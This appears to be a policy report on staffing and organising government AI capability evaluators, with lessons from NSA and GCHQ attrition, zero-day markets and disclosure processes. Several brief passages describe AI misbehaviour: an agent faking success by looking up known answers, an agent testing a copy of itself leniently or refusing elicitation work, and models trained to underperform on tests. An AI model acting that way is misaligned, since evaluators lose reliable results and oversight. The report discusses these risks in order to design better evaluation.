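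The saving depends on how much time people spend checking the agents' work. Suppose agents take over 80% of the hours that go into each experiment, but checking their work takes 10% of the original time. People then spend 30% of the original time on each experiment, so ten people can do the work of about 33. If checking takes 40%, people spend 60% of the original time, and ten people can do the work of about 17.

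Elicitation may need a lot of checking because a failed search looks much like a thorough one. An agent may report that a model lacks an ability when the agent gave up, as Mythos Preview did in its first runs against the weakened AES cipher. It may also report a false success, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it appeared to match a protein tool but had looked up known structures. Evaluators can measure how often an agent misses an ability the model has by using a password-locked model as a positive control.

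Relying on agents also makes evaluators depend on the companies they test. The best agents run on closed models, so a developer can see how a government is testing its products and can cut off access to both the agent and the model under test. The agent may also refuse to help draw out a dangerous ability, and it might test a copy of itself less rigorously. Evaluators can reduce these risks by using one company's agent to test another company's model. For sensitive work, they can run an open-weight agent on their own computers, though in AISI's July comparison such models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking.

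Attackers can use the same agents, so an evaluator that works faster with them isn't necessarily closer to matching attackers. Suppose an evaluator gets a model to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, a criminal group gets it to complete 55%, and a lone amateur gets it to complete 25%. If agents raise the first two scores by 20 points, the evaluator is still 15 points behind the group. If agents also supply skills the amateur lacked and raise that score by 35 points, the amateur catches up with the evaluator at 60%. Without agents, the evaluator would still be at 40%, behind both.

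Better access to models could give a government an advantage over attackers. It can ask a developer for a helpful-only model to do the elicitation, as well as one to test, while an attacker who uses a closed model has to get around its refusals and avoid the company's monitoring. The government loses this advantage if the attacker can do the elicitation with an open-weight agent.

Agents therefore mostly change whom a government should hire, rather than removing the need to hire. It needs fewer people to write scaffolds and more who can recognise a working attack or a workable laboratory protocol. It still needs at least a few people who have trained large models, because someone has to notice when a low score is due to an agent setting up the training run badly. It may also need more infrastructure engineers, since it must also limit and monitor the agents that run the tests.

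## How signals-intelligence agencies found and lost specialists

The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have spent decades trying to keep technical specialists whom companies would pay far more. If they succeeded, governments might also be able to keep AI evaluators on government salaries, provided they can offer whatever made those specialists stay.

### What the agencies offered

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, but NSA and GCHQ hackers can do it lawfully against foreign targets. People who wanted to do that work legally had to work for the state or one of its contractors. They also got to work on problems that no company had, and their results could reach a president or prime minister within days.

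The agencies often trained people from scratch. The American military puts recruits with little computing experience through a cyber analysis course of about six months. A federal scholarship programme pays for students' degrees in return for government work. It has produced more than 4,000 graduates in 20 years and placed over 700 of them at the NSA, according to *Cyber Workforce* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. After their obligation ended, 31% stayed in the same federal job for an average of seven years or more. That is encouraging, but nobody compared them with similar people who had no scholarship.

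Training lets an agency hire people before they are worth much to other employers and get some years of work from them before companies make them offers.

### How fast the specialists left

NSA attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, was 3.3% in 2015 and just under 6% by early 2017, according to a Reuters report that VOA carried. A Washington Post investigation, republished in The Virginia Gazette as *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization* (2018), put attrition at 5.6% among science, technology and mathematics staff and 8–9% among hackers and the people who watch for cyberattacks around the clock.

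GCHQ had the same problem earlier. In 2011 its director, Iain Lobban, told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that he was losing internet "whizzes" every month and could not match the salaries at Microsoft, Google or Amazon (BBC, *GCHQ in Cheltenham struggles to keep 'internet whizzes'*). A year later the committee heard that staff with advanced cyber skills were leaving at up to three times the "corporate average" of 3.4%. Computerworld's *GCHQ '3 times more likely' to lose cyber security skills* presented this as a comparison with the private sector, but the 3.4% seems to be GCHQ's overall rate.

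For comparison, technology companies keep 80% of their staff for two years, according to *Finding 500,000* (Hysen, 2024), testimony to Congress by the technology chief of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). That is a loss of about 10.6% a year. The last column of the table shows how many people would remain after five years if each rate held steady and applied equally to everyone.

| Group | Date | Leaving each year | Left after five years |
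|---|---|---|---|
| All NSA staff | 2015 | 3.3% | 85% |
| All NSA staff | Early 2017 | Just under 6% | 74% |
| NSA science, technology and mathematics staff | About 2017 | 5.6% | 75% |
| NSA hackers and watch staff | About 2017 | 8–9% | 62–66% |
| GCHQ staff with advanced cyber skills | 2011–12 | Up to 10.2% | 58% |
| Technology companies, by Hysen's figure | 2024 | 10.6% | 57% |

Even at the worst of these rates, a state agency would keep more than half of its specialists for five years, about as many as a technology company would. The organisations may have counted departures differently, but the figures suggest that a government can keep at least some of these people.

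The departures hurt the NSA because experienced people left. The agency was filling its vacancies, but a senior intelligence official said that most of the newcomers lacked the experience of the people they replaced. Some groups lost almost half of their staff, according to a former official, and a former employee said that people tended to "quit in packs". If a team of 20 depends on five veterans for its hardest work and two of them leave in a year, attrition is only 10%, but the team has lost 40% of its veterans.

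The attrition figures can't show why departures rose, because several possible causes overlapped. Companies were already paying more in 2015, when an NSA personnel official said that people wrote in exit interviews that they were leaving to double their salaries, according to OODA Loop's *In Fierce Battle for Cyber Talent, Even NSA Struggles to Keep Elites* (2015). The NSA then merged its spying and defensive arms, which left some people unsure of their jobs. Morale had not recovered from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and the security measures that followed later breaches made the work more awkward. President Trump was publicly attacking the intelligence agencies, many people hired in the 1980s were retiring, and the private job market was improving.

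Some of the complaints would have been cheap to fix. One former employee said it was hard to get even simple open-source programming tools, and another said promotion depended more on seniority than skill. An AI evaluator can avoid both problems without matching other employers' salaries.

### What higher pay achieved

The NSA responded with higher pay, more promotions and more chances to work at its other sites. Civilian hackers in American military intelligence now have their own pay scale. Under the 2026 pay table for DCIPS, their personnel system, those with certain certifications earn 65–80% more than base pay. At a fairly junior grade, this raises the starting salary from about $64,000 to $115,000.

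The supplement adds less to senior people's pay because total salary can't exceed $197,200, which is also the most that CAISI offered its cyber specialists. Everyone in the top grade earns that amount, and so does everyone at or above the fifth of twelve steps in the grade below. A promotion to the top grade can therefore bring no raise, just when outside offers are likely to be highest.

The Defense Intelligence Agency can also pay a supplement for technical jobs, and has called it a "powerful recruiting tool" (Federal News Network, *DIA sees STEM pay supplement as a 'powerful recruiting tool'*). That is the agency's opinion about recruiting, and it doesn't show that anyone stayed longer.

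It is no clearer whether higher pay helped GCHQ keep its specialists. By early 2012 the agency had adopted a bonus for specialist skills at the suggestion of the Intelligence and Security Committee, but the committee then heard that losses had got worse. The bonus had been in place for only months, and losses might have been higher without it. GCHQ introduced more flexible pay packages in 2013. Four years later the committee was still warning that the growth of cyber work depended on recruiting and keeping specialists, as quoted in Business Insider's *Britain is having trouble recruiting new spies*. The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* reported that the agency's headcount had fallen to its lowest in three years, using figures from the committee's *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023). Slow hiring, the pandemic and the salary gap all contributed. The pay measures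 didn't end the problem, and the fall in headcount doesn't show whether they eased it.

#### A new pay system at Homeland Security

DHS tried the most ambitious reform. In 2014, Congress let the department design a separate personnel system for cyber staff, and the department launched it in November 2021. Under this system, DHS assesses applicants on their skills and considers market rates when setting their pay, outside the usual federal grades.

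The system made few hires. DHS had expected 150 job offers in the first fiscal year but had made only about 80 hires by April 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). By May 2024 it had hired 189 of nearly 25,000 applicants, while the department had almost 2,000 vacancies for cyber staff. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports that the department's inspector general, its internal auditor, later counted several hundred hires against an estimated 2,000. Hysen acknowledged that the launch had taken too long. Higher pay also does little to speed up security clearances, which he acknowledged sometimes set the pace of hiring.

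Hysen also reported that 94% of the people hired this way stayed for two years. But fewer than 80 people had joined early enough, by about June 2022, to have reached two years when he testified. More than half of the system's staff were also in junior grades. He said DHS needed data over a longer period, so the figure is only a promising early sign.

In November 2025 the technology chief of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency leading the administration's deportations, said that it would "exploit" the system for its own hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). A hiring system built for scarce specialists may end up being used by whichever part of a department has the most money to hire.

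#### Retention bonuses

CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, paid more than $138 million in retention bonuses from 2020 to 2024. In September 2025, the inspector general found that CISA had kept no records of who received them (Smalley, *DHS inspector general*). The bonuses were worth $21,000–25,000 a year, and more than 40% of the staff got one. Of the recipients, 240 worked in support jobs unrelated to cybersecurity (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA at Risk After OIG Accuses it of Wasting Federal Funds*). At those rates, their bonuses cost $5–6 million a year.

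CISA employees told Cybersecurity Dive that the bonuses were a big reason they had stayed. One argued that people who write cyber strategy also need to understand the subject, while another said that people with no connection to cyber had abused the programme. Their account is believable, though employees have an obvious interest in keeping a bonus, and it is almost the only evidence available. Without a list of recipients, nobody can check whether they stayed longer than their colleagues.

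Agencies rarely evaluate their staffing schemes well. GAO asked civilian agencies about 129 schemes for hiring, training and keeping cyber staff, and found that they had evaluated only 13, even in part. The Department of Energy compared departure rates before and after it introduced a bonus. Rates fell in four of eight important kinds of job, rose slightly in three and stayed the same in one. A result at least this good would occur half the time by chance if the bonus had no effect and each of the seven rates that changed was equally likely to rise or fall. In a survey, 61% of recipients said that the bonus had actively supported their decision to stay, but recipients have an interest in keeping the bonus.

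PSHRA, an association of public-sector personnel managers, reports that the armed forces spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses between 2017 and 2021. Most of the career fields GAO examined stayed more than 80% staffed, although four of six in the Marine Corps had fallen below that by 2021. Staffing levels also depend on recruitment and on how many posts an agency creates, so these figures don't show how much effect the bonuses had.

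A proper test would give the bonus to a random selection of eligible people and withhold it from the rest. It would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attrition from 9% to 6% in one year. CISA's spending would have covered very roughly that many bonuses a year, so with better records it could have learned something about their effect. At an AI evaluator with 100 technical staff, the same effect would mean six departures a year instead of nine. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the evaluator will have to choose its pay measures largely on judgement.

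### When a government cuts its own specialists

In 2025 the NSA met a goal of shedding about 2,000 people through dismissals, voluntary departures and paid early resignations, according to three people familiar with the agency cited in Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That is about 5% of the agency's staff, which the state of Maryland puts at 39,000, according to Defense One (2025). A similar number would have left in a single year at the 2017 rate, but the NSA was then refilling the posts rather than trying to shrink. It isn't known how many of the 2,000 were technical specialists. Offers of paid resignation probably appeal most to people who can quickly find another job, and that includes most good hackers.

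CISA lost much more, about a third of its staff, and in August 2026 lawmakers asked GAO to find out which capabilities had gone with them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). An agency with 9% annual attrition and no replacements would take more than four years to lose that share. CISA had paid retention bonuses for five years, but they could not prevent losses caused by a change of policy.

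Both agencies then wanted people back. By September 2026, CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). That month the NSA announced another reorganisation, into five mission centres, one of them for AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). The NSA was also "begging" former employees to return, according to Francis (2026, *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*).

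### Unit 8200 and short service

Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, is built on the assumption that most of its people will leave. Israel drafts most of its Jewish citizens at 18. The army tests teenagers before the draft, and Unit 8200 gets an early choice of the most able. It trains them intensively for some months, then puts them to work on real operations. Most serve two to three years, though some commit to longer in return for advanced training or an officer's post. Many then join or found technology companies, as Gil Shwed did when he co-founded the security company Check Point. The army can recall former members as reservists for years afterwards, and did so on a large scale after October 2023.

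Relying on conscripts, as Israel does, requires a lot of training. An NSA hacker who has an 8.5% chance of leaving each year stays for about 12 years on average. A conscript who serves for three years has to be replaced four times as often, and six months of training takes up a sixth of that service, compared with about 4% of the NSA hacker's. Israel can sustain this because the draft lets the army choose from a whole year's 18-year-olds, who can't refuse to serve in order to work for a company like Google.

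The success of the unit's veterans is weak evidence for its short-service model, because the army selects people who would probably have done well anyway. The unit's best-known failure is also inconclusive. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that an analyst in the unit had warned, three months before the 7 October attack, that Hamas was rehearsing such an assault. According to the newspaper, a colonel outside the unit dismissed the warning. The analyst was a veteran, not a conscript on a first tour. The episode suggests that even a unit built on short service needs some people who stay, and that correct findings are useful only if someone with authority acts on them.

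Britain and the United States cannot copy this because they have no draft. AISI's temporary appointments and "tours of duty" resemble conscripts' short service, but the recruits are volunteers who have other offers and have usually been trained elsewhere. A two-year appointment is worthwhile for an experienced model trainer who is useful within weeks, but makes little sense for a beginner who needs 18 months to learn to train large models and would leave six months later. Recalling former staff could work better for AI than for spying, because people who left for an AI company would return knowing its latest methods, though they would also have an interest in the company's success.

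### Whether the comparison holds for AI evaluators

A hopeful reading of this record goes as follows:

1. The agencies kept most of their specialists although companies paid far more.
2. They did it by offering work, training and a purpose that companies couldn't offer.
3. AI evaluators can offer the same things.
4. AI evaluators can therefore keep specialists too.

The attrition figures support the claim that the agencies kept most people, at least while governments wanted them to. It is less certain that people stayed because of the work itself, although NSA veterans suggest they did, and departures rose when morale fell. For a long time few companies wanted to hire hackers, so many of the agencies' people had nowhere better to go. By 2018 American employers were trying to fill more than 270,000 cybersecurity jobs, some of them paying $200,000 or more. The NSA's deputy director, George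 Barnes, said that the big change was an imbalance of supply and demand between the outside and the inside. If he was right, the agencies had kept people partly because the outside job market was weak. AI evaluators are starting out in an extremely strong job market.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that evaluators can offer the same things. AI companies can also legally elicit dangerous abilities from models, and Anthropic advertised almost the same job as CAISI, so governments are not the only employers offering this work. An evaluator could offer exclusive work, such as testing models with classified data or undisclosed software flaws, but only to staff with the necessary clearance and computers.

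The companies have an even greater advantage in training specialists. Signals-intelligence agencies taught skills that no other employer taught, but AI companies now teach people to train the largest models and pay them well while they learn. A government that wants these people usually has to hire them when they already command market salaries. It could still recruit some of them earlier through scholarships, but it would need large computers for them to learn on.

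Hackers at the NSA had better tools than hackers in the private sector. Government AI evaluators lack that advantage, because AI companies have the best models and their staff use them months before an evaluator sees them.

Evaluation may be less exciting than operations, too. A hacker who gets into a foreign network knows at once that the attack worked, and someone may act on the intelligence the same week. An evaluator writes a report, and the developer decides what to do about it. Some people prefer evaluation because the work is meant to prevent harm and doesn't involve spying on anyone. AISI has recruited people who turned down far more money, but it is too soon to know how long this appeal will last.

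An intelligence officer's knowledge of a target may take ten years to build, and much of it stays useful. Elicitation methods go out of date much faster, so an evaluation team loses less than an intelligence agency when a specialist leaves after three years, and gains more from a replacement who has just come from industry. The loss is still serious in a small team. If an institute has three people who can train large models and each has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, there is a 27% chance that at least one will leave.

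Evaluators also have things to offer that neither the agencies nor the companies can match:

- **Early access to rival models.** This depends on agreements with the developers, and people who joined for it would have had reason to look elsewhere if the September 2026 interruption had lasted.
- **Publication.** NSA hackers can't show anyone their best work. AISI's researchers publish papers and free software under their own names, which should help with recruiting academics. It also advertises them to the companies, so it may shorten their stay.
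- **Independence.** An evaluator's findings can't hurt its employer's sales. This is probably the hardest of the three for a company to imitate.

All three are cheap to provide and easy to take away. At both the NSA and GCHQ, attrition was higher among the scarcest specialists than across the agency as a whole. To judge the effect of losing one of the three, an evaluator should therefore count departures separately for model trainers, agent builders and attack specialists, and ask each person who leaves why they are going.

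## What state programs for software flaws show

A state that can't keep enough hackers can still buy what hackers produce. It pays most for a zero-day flaw together with an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Like a method for eliciting a dangerous ability from an AI model, a zero-day is secret knowledge about someone else's software that both attackers and defenders want. Governments have decades of experience with finding, buying, storing and losing zero-days.

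### Four ways to get a zero-day

A state can get zero-days from its own researchers, from contractors, from brokers who resell those found by others, or by making companies report flaws to it. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares how the United States and China do this. It relies mainly on about thirty interviews. Several interviewees sell exploits to governments, so they have a financial interest in describing the market as underfunded.

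The US government makes some exploits itself but increasingly buys them. Large defence contractors such as L3Harris hold the main contracts and pass much of the specialist work to small firms. An exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work, so a small firm may live on one or two sales a year. Large contractors can survive the gaps between sales and afford the audits and security clearances that the contracts require.

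Researchers without government contacts usually sell software flaws through brokers. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a flaw a researcher sells for $100,000 might eventually cost a government $750,000 to $1 million. The buyer often can't find out who discovered the flaw or whether another government has already bought it.

Since 2021, China has also required technology companies operating there, including foreign ones, to tell the government about flaws within 48 hours of discovering them. The government encourages them to include code that demonstrates the flaw. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba found a serious flaw in Log4j, a component of much of the world's software, and reported it to the American maintainers instead of the government. Chinese regulators suspended a security partnership with Alibaba for six months.

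A 48-hour lead is short but may be enough, because some users take months to install a fix and Chinese groups often keep exploiting flaws that are already public. There is also some evidence that the state uses the reports it receives. Researchers found in 2017 that a national database run by China's Ministry of State Security delayed publishing flaws useful for spying.

| Source | Cost | Secrecy | Skill left in government |
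|---|---|---|---|
| Own researchers | Salaries and years of training | Few outsiders know | High while they stay |
| Contractors | Fees that also cover months without a find | Contractors' staff know | Some, if the two staffs work together |
| Brokers | Up to ten times what the finder receives | The finder and every broker may know | Very little |
| Duty to report | Very low for each flaw | The maker knows and can fix it | Little practice in finding flaws |

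China combines several of these sources. It also runs large hacking contests and recruits from them, so it doesn't rely on company reports to develop skill. In the United States, firms told DeSombre Bernsen that graduates needed at least another year of training before they could produce a marketable exploit, and an agency that only buys exploits doesn't provide that training.

### What RAND measured

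The best public data on zero-days come from a private group of exploit developers, which gave RAND its records for 2002 to 2016. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* counts 207 exploits in them. From these records, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that an exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

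Once the group had found a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. DeSombre Bernsen's report gives a longer figure, six to eighteen months, but that includes the search for the flaw. It also describes the market of 2025, when breaking into a modern phone usually meant linking several exploits.

In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock. If an agency holds 50 flaws and each has an independent 5.7% chance of rediscovery, it should expect to lose about three a year, with a 95% chance of losing at least one. The true rediscovery rate is probably higher, because Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public, and a foreign agency that found the same flaw would have kept it secret.

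Flaws that the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. If a bought exploit and a home-made one each cost $1 million, the bought one would cost about $710,000 per year of use and the home-made one about $145,000. Ablon and Bogart suggest this may be a reason to do the work in-house. The comparison isn't a fair test, though, since the flaws the group bought may have differed in kind from those it found itself.

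All these figures describe one group's work before AI models could find flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. If many people run similar models on the same software, they will often find the same flaws, so a secret stock of flaws should now lose its value faster than it did in RAND's data.

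### Who decides whether to keep a flaw

A government that finds a zero-day can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it for spying. The United States makes this choice through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which began in 2010 and received a new public charter in 2017. It works roughly like this:

1. An agency that obtains a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
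2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how disclosing or keeping the flaw would affect their work.
3. If they disagree, a board of agency representatives votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. Otherwise the board reconsiders a year later, or immediately if it learns that someone else is exploiting the flaw.

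The 2017 charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding need to use the flaw. Officials have said that more than 90% of the flaws reviewed end in disclosure, but for years they gave no totals. The first count came in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new, and the board had withheld the other ten in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 the makers then fixed.

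The page leaves out how many flaws the government kept. If the 90% claim held for new flaws in 2023, the board kept only about three of them. At that rate, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released. That is possible, but the government may also have kept a larger share in some earlier years.

The review doesn't cover every flaw either. DeSombre Bernsen writes that every flaw sold to the US government goes through it unless an agency gets a waiver. But Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt, and that sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. If so, the review misses the flaws that other buyers are most likely to hold.

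Britain's GCHQ published its own process in 2018. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw, starting from the position that disclosure is best, and a more senior board handles cases the panel can't agree on. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs the committee that oversees both. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year, and an independent judicial commissioner oversees the process. The published account doesn't include the number of flaws GCHQ keeps secret.

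More discoveries mean more work for these boards. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), by Michael Daniel and the researcher Jason Healey, argues that the US process has to change because AI will produce so many new flaws. Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA had been reviewing its flaws, under its own version of the policy. The government has also announced Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearing house for flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say its promises were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

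### How the tools got out

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The tools it released in April 2017 included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

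In May, WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. That November the White House published the new equities charter amid what The Washington Times (2017) described as growing concern about the hoarding of exploits.

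RAND's 5.7% would have been a poor guide to this risk, because it covers only independent discovery of a flaw, and the Shadow Brokers didn't have to discover anything. An agency that decides to keep a flaw also has to consider the chance that someone will steal its whole stock at once.

The risk remains when a contractor holds the tools. In October 2025 Peter Williams, the former general manager of Trenchant, the part of L3Harris that develops hacking tools, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, over three years he took at least eight components of exploits meant only for the American government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government, in return for promises of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The department put his employer's loss at $35 million. Security clearances offer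 little protection against a trusted manager who later decides to sell.

### Buying skill without being able to judge it

An AI evaluator that is short of staff could hire a company to do its elicitation and get results much sooner than by training its own people. But judging by the exploit market, it may then be unable to tell good work from bad. Some American agencies can't turn a single exploit into a working operation, so they buy complete systems. Even a skilled buyer has to take a seller's word that nobody else has the same flaw.

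Buyers of exploits can run an exploit to see whether it works. But an elicitation contractor's most important finding may be that a model can't do something, and the client can't check that by running anything. So the lesson applies even more strongly to AI testing than to the exploit trade.

The evaluator could test a contractor with positive controls, by giving it ten models with hidden abilities, mixed in with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the abilities it finds. A contractor that finds all ten has, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 74% on models of that kind. But building those models takes the fine-tuning skill that governments find hardest to hire. Like the NSA, which buys exploits but has staff who can take them apart, an evaluator can therefore buy most of its elicitation but still needs a few people who could do it themselves.

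A government could also gather information with little effort by requiring developers to report the best scores their own staff have obtained, along with the methods. How much it learned would depend on how thoroughly each company tests, and a company that must report every alarming result has a reason to look less carefully. The reports would help the evaluator decide where to start, but it would still have to test the models itself.

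### Storing dangerous methods

An evaluator that does its job well accumulates things attackers would want: hacking scaffolds, training data for dangerous skills, transcripts of successful attacks, and models it has fine-tuned to be as capable as possible. The NSA has far more experience with secrecy than any AI institute, and it failed to protect a similar collection.

The harm from a theft would depend on what the thief took. Instructions for getting round a closed model's safeguards lose their value when the developer changes the safeguards. Losing a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model would be much worse, because the copy would keep working for as long as anyone had chips to run it. A stolen model trained to find and exploit flaws would also be worse than EternalBlue in one respect, because it could be used to find new flaws, while EternalBlue relied on a flaw that Microsoft could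 fix.

An evaluator could limit what a thief can steal by keeping less, but other evaluators can't reproduce a result without the materials. Deleting the fine-tuned model's weights after checking the result, while keeping the training data and code in separate places, seems a reasonable compromise. A thief would then have to steal both the data and the code and pay for the training, which would be expensive for a large model but cheap for a small biological one.

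Guarding against insiders requires a different precaution. Williams ran the business, so rules that bind only junior staff would not have stopped him. Requiring two people to approve any copy of a dangerous model, including a copy for the director, would at least force an insider who wanted to sell the model to find an accomplice.

### Divided aims

The NSA wants software flaws for its operations, and it also runs the secretariat of the process that decides whether to disclose them. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public can't tell how often agencies with offensive missions outvote the defensive ones. One argument for the arrangement is that people who break into systems best understand how dangerous a flaw is. But without published votes, outsiders can't judge whether that knowledge leads to more disclosure or less.

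UK AISI and its American counterpart don't hack foreign networks, so they have no such use for what they find. The NSA does, and under Executive Order 14409 it decides which models count as covered frontier models. Suppose its testers discover a scaffold that greatly improves a model's hacking. Telling the developer would let it strengthen its safeguards against criminals who build the same thing, but keeping quiet may give the agency a better tool for its own operations. This is a concern about incentives, and no case is known so far, but the agency had the same incentives with EternalBlue.

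Civilian evaluators face a milder conflict of aims. Publishing a method helps other institutes test properly but also helps attackers. Telling only the developer seems safer, but the developer might then train its next model to do badly on that test without removing the ability. The evaluator would lose a good test and might take false reassurance from the new score.

### How long the knowledge lasts

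The comparison with zero-days is weakest on time. The group RAND studied typically spent 22 days building an exploit that lasted 6.9 years, less than 1% of the exploit's life. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. An evaluator that spent 22 days eliciting Opus 4.5's abilities would have used almost a third of the time that it was Anthropic's newest Opus model.

This makes a stock of past results much less valuable to an evaluator than a stock of exploits is to a spy agency. It also weakens the case against buying. Bought exploits have a short life, which is a serious drawback for an agency whose own exploits last for years. That matters less to an evaluator, whose results are all out of date within months. An evaluator most needs to keep the ability to repeat the work quickly on the next model.

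Methods for drawing out capabilities, however, stay useful longer than scores do. Training on a few good examples brought out hidden abilities in the small models of 2024 and again in AISI's larger models in 2025. Old scores can also remain relevant, because people keep using open-weight models after better ones appear.

### An equities process for elicitation methods

Evaluators could adopt a procedure of their own for deciding whom to tell about a dangerous method. They couldn't simply copy the one for software flaws, because a developer can't remove an ability from a model as easily as a software maker can fix a flaw, and can't change downloaded copies of an open model at all. The default should therefore depend on who can act on the information:

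| What the evaluator has found | Who can act on it | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| A way round a closed model's safeguards | The developer, often within days | Tell the developer at once |
| A scaffold or training method that brings out a dangerous ability in a closed model | The developer, by adding safeguards or delaying release | Tell the developer and trusted evaluators; publish the score without the method |
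| The same for an open-weight model | Those who defend likely targets | Warn them; publish the score without the method |
| A test that works only while developers don't know its content | The evaluator | Keep the tasks private, report the result and replace the tasks regularly |

The American timetable would be too slow for model testing. It allows up to 13 business days from submission to disclosure, well over half of the roughly 21 business days in a 30-day testing period. Evaluators should be able to tell a developer what they find without waiting for a meeting, and should need approval only to *withhold* it. A yearly review is also too infrequent. If open models match the hacking ability of closed ones within four to seven months, a method that an evaluator keeps secret because only a closed model is capable enough to use it could become usable by anyone before the first review. A review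 every three months would catch most such cases.

The people who decide whether to disclose a method should include someone responsible for defending hospitals, power companies and other likely targets. An agency that wants to use the methods could give evidence but shouldn't run the process or vote. Each year the evaluator should publish how many methods it disclosed, how many it kept secret, and how many disclosures led a developer to change something. The American report for 2023 gives only the number of software flaws disclosed.

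## Ways of organising the work

Governments can give capability testing to five kinds of organisation:

- **A civilian research institute** in an ordinary ministry, such as UK AISI or CAISSI.
- **A unit of an intelligence agency.** The NSA has taken on this role under Executive Order 14409.
- **A national laboratory or FFRDC.** An FFRDC (federally funded research and development center) is a research centre that the US government pays for and an outside body, usually a university or non-profit, runs.
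- **Outside contractors and non-profits**, such as Scale AI, Irregular and METR.
- **A regulator that checks the developer's own elicitation** instead of repeating it. The EU AI Office could work this way.

The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Test | Civilian institute | Intelligence agency | Laboratory or FFRDC | Contractor or non-profit | Checking regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting staff | Good for people who want to publish | Good for hackers, unknown for model trainers | Free of civil-service pay scales | Fast hiring, often better pay | Needs few people, but they must be experts |
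| Knowledge of real attackers | Mostly borrowed | Best | Good in its sponsor's field | Varies | Little |
| Secure computing | Little for classified work | Best | Good | Usually none | Needs little |
| Access to closed models | By agreement | By agreement, under government pressure | Through its sponsor | On the developer's terms | By law |
| Independence from companies | Good | Good | Good | Weak if the developer pays | Relies on the developer's evidence |
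| Independence from politicians | Weak without legal protection | Weak | Moderate | Good, unless the state is the main client | Depends on the law |
| Freedom to publish | High while ministers allow it | Very low | The sponsor decides | The contract decides | The law decides |

A government can use different organisations for different tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts candidates in two steps, first by whether they are capable of developing a test and then by whether they are suitable. For instance, an AI company may be the most capable tester of its own model's hacking ability but unsuitable because it wants to sell the model.

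### One design in two countries

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are both research units inside government departments, and neither can regulate, yet they have fared very differently. AISI has far more money and, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, more than three times as many staff. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may report its findings privately, which makes the comparison imperfect.

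CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body to get access for safety testing, and that it published an evaluation within a week. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, credits its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Politicians can withdraw the first three, and the staff would probably leave if that happened.

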